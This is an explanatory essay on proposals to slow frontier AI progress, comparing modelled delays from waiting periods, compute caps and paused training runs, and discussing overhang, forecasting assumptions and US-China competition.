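*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) argued that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time to improve alignment. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) tested whether Amodei's proposed waiting period would gain that much time before superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human). *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), written for the AI Futures Project, modelled the same waiting period and Anthropic's decision to delay a pretraining run by six weeks. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) estimated the effect of capping the share of a company's compute that goes to making models more capable.

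| Restriction | Milestone | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5 to 5 months |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days |
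| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days |
| 15% cap on compute for capabilities research | Intelligence explosion | About a year |

The superintelligence figures come from Gould and Bostock, the cap figure comes from Larsen and Dean, and the rest are Lifland's medians. The figures share a model or come from the same group, so their agreement about waiting periods isn't independent confirmation.

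A waiting period has a limited effect because research continues with the best model already in use, which Gould and Bostock describe as only slightly behind. Suppose a company needs four more generations of models to reach a milestone, and each new model doubles the speed of research, so the generations take 240, 120, 60 and 30 days. If the company must wait 60 days before using each new model, it works at half speed with the older one during that time and loses 30 days. The four waits add 120 days in total, and 14-day waits would add 28. These invented numbers illustrate how repeated waits can cause a total delay that is longer than a single wait but still far shorter than a year.

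Lifland calls his set-up generous. He assumed that the wait began in January 2027 and applied to every incremental improvement, whereas Amodei would apply it only to significantly stronger models.

A compute cap slows all the research, not just the start of each generation. In Larsen and Dean's example, a company uses 64% of its compute for capabilities research, including experiments, data generation, training and the AI systems that help with these. Capping that share at 15% would cut the compute for this research by a factor of 4.3. Research would probably slow by less, because companies would drop their least useful experiments first. If it slowed to a third of its former speed, six months of research would take 18 months, a delay of one year. The AI Futures Project's median forecast puts the automation of nearly all white-collar work in July 2027, roughly six months away.

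This rough calculation matches Larsen and Dean's estimate, but they call their estimate rough and aren't very confident in any detail of their proposal. The cap also depends on honest accounting. Companies would log and classify their computing jobs and publish the totals, and an outside auditor would check them. On the proposal's website, Larsen and Dean argue that extra auditing measures could limit the error to about 6%, even if companies tried to cheat. If that means six percentage points, a company reporting 15% could be using 21%.

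Anthropic's six-week delay has the smallest effect because it postpones one training run while research continues. When the run starts, the company can use any better methods it has found in the meantime and so make up much of the lost time. Lifland thinks the estimate of this effect is slightly too low.

### The assumptions behind the dates

It is uncertain how fast AI systems will acquire research taste, the judgement that good researchers use to choose experiments and interpret results. In *AI Takeoff*, ronbodkin (2026) built a variant of the AI Futures Project's model that separates two parts of this judgement, predicting whether an improvement found in small experiments will carry over to a large run and recognising whether what is being measured is what matters. Feedback on the second is harder to get, so ronbodkin assumed that AI systems would improve at it by 0.5 standard deviations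 per year of progress at the 2025 pace, instead of 3.

That one change moved the date for automating nearly all white-collar work from June 2027 to February 2029. The 20-month difference is longer than any delay in the table.

Some of this uncertainty cancels out because both simulations in a comparison use the same assumptions, but the delay can still depend on those assumptions. In the rough calculation above, a cap that slows research to a third of its speed adds two months for every month of research remaining. If 25 months remained instead of six, the delay would be more than four years. By contrast, waiting periods matter more when progress is accelerating quickly, as the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* also projects.

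A second modelling approach rules out an intelligence explosion driven by software alone. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) assumes that better methods come from experiments whose only input is compute. Halving the growth rate of compute therefore halves the growth rate of time horizon, so the doubling time would rise from 131 days, METR's recent estimate, to 262. In one projection based on OpenAI's expected compute, models reach one-month time horizons at 80% reliability seven years later than the simple trend implies. If this model is right, limiting compute could delay progress by years, while waiting to use AIs as researchers would achieve little.

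*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) offers some evidence about how much research depends on compute. Barnett catalogued 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and found that the compute needed to develop the more demanding ones had doubled each year. If that continues, a fixed cap on research compute will rule out more innovations every year. However, researchers may have used more compute partly because they had it, in which case a cap would slow them less.

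Forecasters also disagree about whether the explosion in these simulations is near. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reports that Ege Erdil sees about a 20% chance of an explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project puts the chance above 50%.

### What the simulations leave out

None of these models measures whether smaller steps make capabilities easier to predict. The simulated developers don't make forecasts, and they never miss abilities in tests or cross thresholds by surprise. So a delay of 126 days counts the same however much evaluators learn from it.

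The models also don't include a limit tied to forecast error, but the earlier worked example shows roughly what its effect would be. Starting from a score of 80, the developer could increase effective compute in steps of about 6x, 3x and 2x, or 36x in total. If effective compute grows 50x a year, that takes 11 months. A month of testing after each step would add three months if all other progress stopped during the tests, and less if research continued. The longest delay would probably come after these steps, when the model was too close to the threshold for the developer to take another useful step until the safeguards were ready. To simulate that delay, researchers would need to estimate how long the safeguards take to build.

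The timing of a delay matters as well as its length. The AI Futures Project found that capping research compute at a constant percentage adds most of the delay at relatively low levels of capability. The project would prefer the delay to come later, when the risks are higher and stronger AI systems can help with safety research. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* similarly argues that a pause doesn't maximise the time spent in the most critical range of capabilities, and recommends restrictions on research compute that change as AI develops. A step limit based on forecast error would concentrate the delay near each threshold, which helps only if the developer has put the threshold in the right place.

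### Overhang

An overhang is unused compute, algorithms or capability that allows a fast catch-up once a limit ends. Loss limits and waiting periods can each create one. Larsen and colleagues point out that under compute reallocation, the overhang is the compute itself, which a company could move back to capabilities research. In the earlier example, returning that research's share from 15% to 64% would immediately give researchers 4.3 times as much compute.

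annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, would therefore let companies continue training during a waiting period and restrict only the internal use of new models. Blocking the next stage of training would store up algorithms and encourage developers to submit fewer checkpoints for testing.

Suppose a government freezes the effective compute of new models for six months while chips and methods keep improving at a combined 50x a year. By the end of the freeze, a developer could train a model with 7.1 times the effective compute of its last one. The government could then remove the limit or let it double every month. The table shows effective compute as a multiple of its level when the freeze began, and ignores training time.

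| Month | No freeze | Limit removed at once | Limit doubles monthly | No catch-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 7.1x | 1x | 1x | 1x |
| 7 | 9.8x | 9.8x | 2x | 1.4x |
| 9 | 19x | 19x | 8x | 2.7x |
| 11 | 36x | 36x | 32x | 5.1x |
| 12 | 50x | 50x | 50x | 7.1x |

If the government removes the limit all at once, a developer could wait until month 7 and take a single step of 9.8x. With a score of 80 and a threshold of 100, as in the worked example, that step has about a 6% chance of crossing the threshold. If the limit doubles monthly, the developer reaches 8x in month 9 after three steps. As long as it can finish its tests each month and the scores match its forecasts, the chance of unexpectedly crossing the threshold during those steps is below 0.01%.

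Either way, the developer is back on its original path by month 12. Raising the limit gradually keeps the steps small but doesn't preserve the delay. In the last column, the developer can't use anything stored up during the freeze, so it resumes at the old rate and stays six months behind.

According to AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, a limit on training compute leads to faster progress later only if two conditions hold:

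- The limit ends suddenly, or developers find a way around it.
- Developers can largely catch up to where they would have been without it.

A limit could end suddenly because it expires, a court strikes it down, or a government lifts it out of fear of a rival's progress. AI Impacts considers this plausible but far from inevitable, and suggests planning what will follow the limit, perhaps a gradually rising ceiling.

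AI Impacts expects developers to catch up only partly after a pause. A training run of 10^28 operations would go better if the developer had already learned from one of 10^27. Stronger models also bring in revenue, investment, talent and useful data, and they speed up research, so a company that stops building them loses some of what it needs to catch up. But AI Impacts doesn't know how large these effects are, and doubts that there is a good historical parallel, which would be a technology whose inputs grew steadily until something external paused them.

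Even if pacing does create an overhang, the overhang may do less harm than the delay prevented. It is most dangerous if the catch-up happens just as models are becoming very dangerous, because time for safety work is especially valuable then.

### Competition between developers and between countries

A leading developer that can catch up quickly after a pause may keep most of its lead, but the sudden catch-up is more dangerous. A slower restart is safer, but competitors that kept going may have overtaken the developer. A common limit reduces the risk of being overtaken only among the companies it covers.

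The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* estimates that the United States leads China in AI capabilities by four to eight months, and that China would take about a year to catch up if US companies stopped, because much of its progress comes from copying American algorithms and training on the outputs of American models. The 126-day delay from a 60-day wait would use about a third of that year, while a one-year delay from a compute cap would use nearly all of it. This comparison may be too pessimistic, since slower US progress also gives Chinese companies less to copy. US companies could also use the delay to improve their security. If they don't, China could steal their most capable models, and a larger lead would then be of little use.

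The gap in compute is larger than the gap in capabilities. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as two Chinese developers, Minimax and Zhipu AI, combined. Anthropic credits US export controls with helping protect this advantage and argues that democracies must stay ahead.

Amodei therefore wants to slow down without giving up the US lead. In his September essay, he proposed that companies in democratic countries coordinate first, with government help where the law makes this difficult, and that their governments then seek agreements with authoritarian states. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei answers the objection about China by saying that the United States has other ways to restrain China and a large enough advantage to take reasonable precautions. This is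 a good defence of a delay of a few months, but it is less convincing for the extra year or two that Amodei hopes for, because China could catch up in that time.

Some opponents of pacing doubt that companies could restart after a long halt. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, wolajacy (2026) argues that recent progress depends on a surge of investment that would be hard to revive after a pause, leaving only slow improvements in chips to drive progress. wolajacy considers never developing superintelligence worse than accepting a moderate existential risk. The AI Futures Project's model uses a fixed projection of compute growth, so it would underestimate the delay if investment collapsed. But the objection is weaker against compute reallocation, which could increase revenue. In one of Larsen and Dean's illustrations, the share of compute serving customers rises from 19%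 to 51%.

In *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, Trent (2026) suspects that pacing would protect the companies already in the lead. A limit on how far a company may advance beyond the existing frontier could partly avoid this by leaving smaller competitors free to catch up. But expensive audits that applied to everyone would still favour large companies.

Other critics think Amodei's proposals are far too weak. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the 14-day wait inadequate. Even if the wait stopped all research each time, the total delay over six generations of models would be only 84 days.

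The AI Futures Project also considers the proposals insufficient. Lifland writes that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the US lead, so it would probably require an international agreement. The group would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and try to negotiate an agreement with China. If that failed and China seemed determined to race, the group would have the United States resume as slowly as it could without losing. In the group's scenario *AI 2040: Plan A*, which it describes as a recommendation and not a prediction, a US-Chinese agreement delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Rodriguez and Cox report that the team gives something like this scenario a 5% to 20% chance of happening, and that Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe even then.

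More compute also accumulates during a longer agreement. Plan A tries to deter cheating through mutually assured compute destruction, under which a country that broke the agreement would lose its data centres. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* objects that detecting a violation might take days, by which time an intelligence explosion could be over. The cheating country could also copy its new models and algorithms elsewhere before anyone destroyed its chips. An agreement that let capabilities rise in small, tested steps would leave less unused capability to exploit than a ten-year freeze, but it would still need a way to detect cheating quickly.
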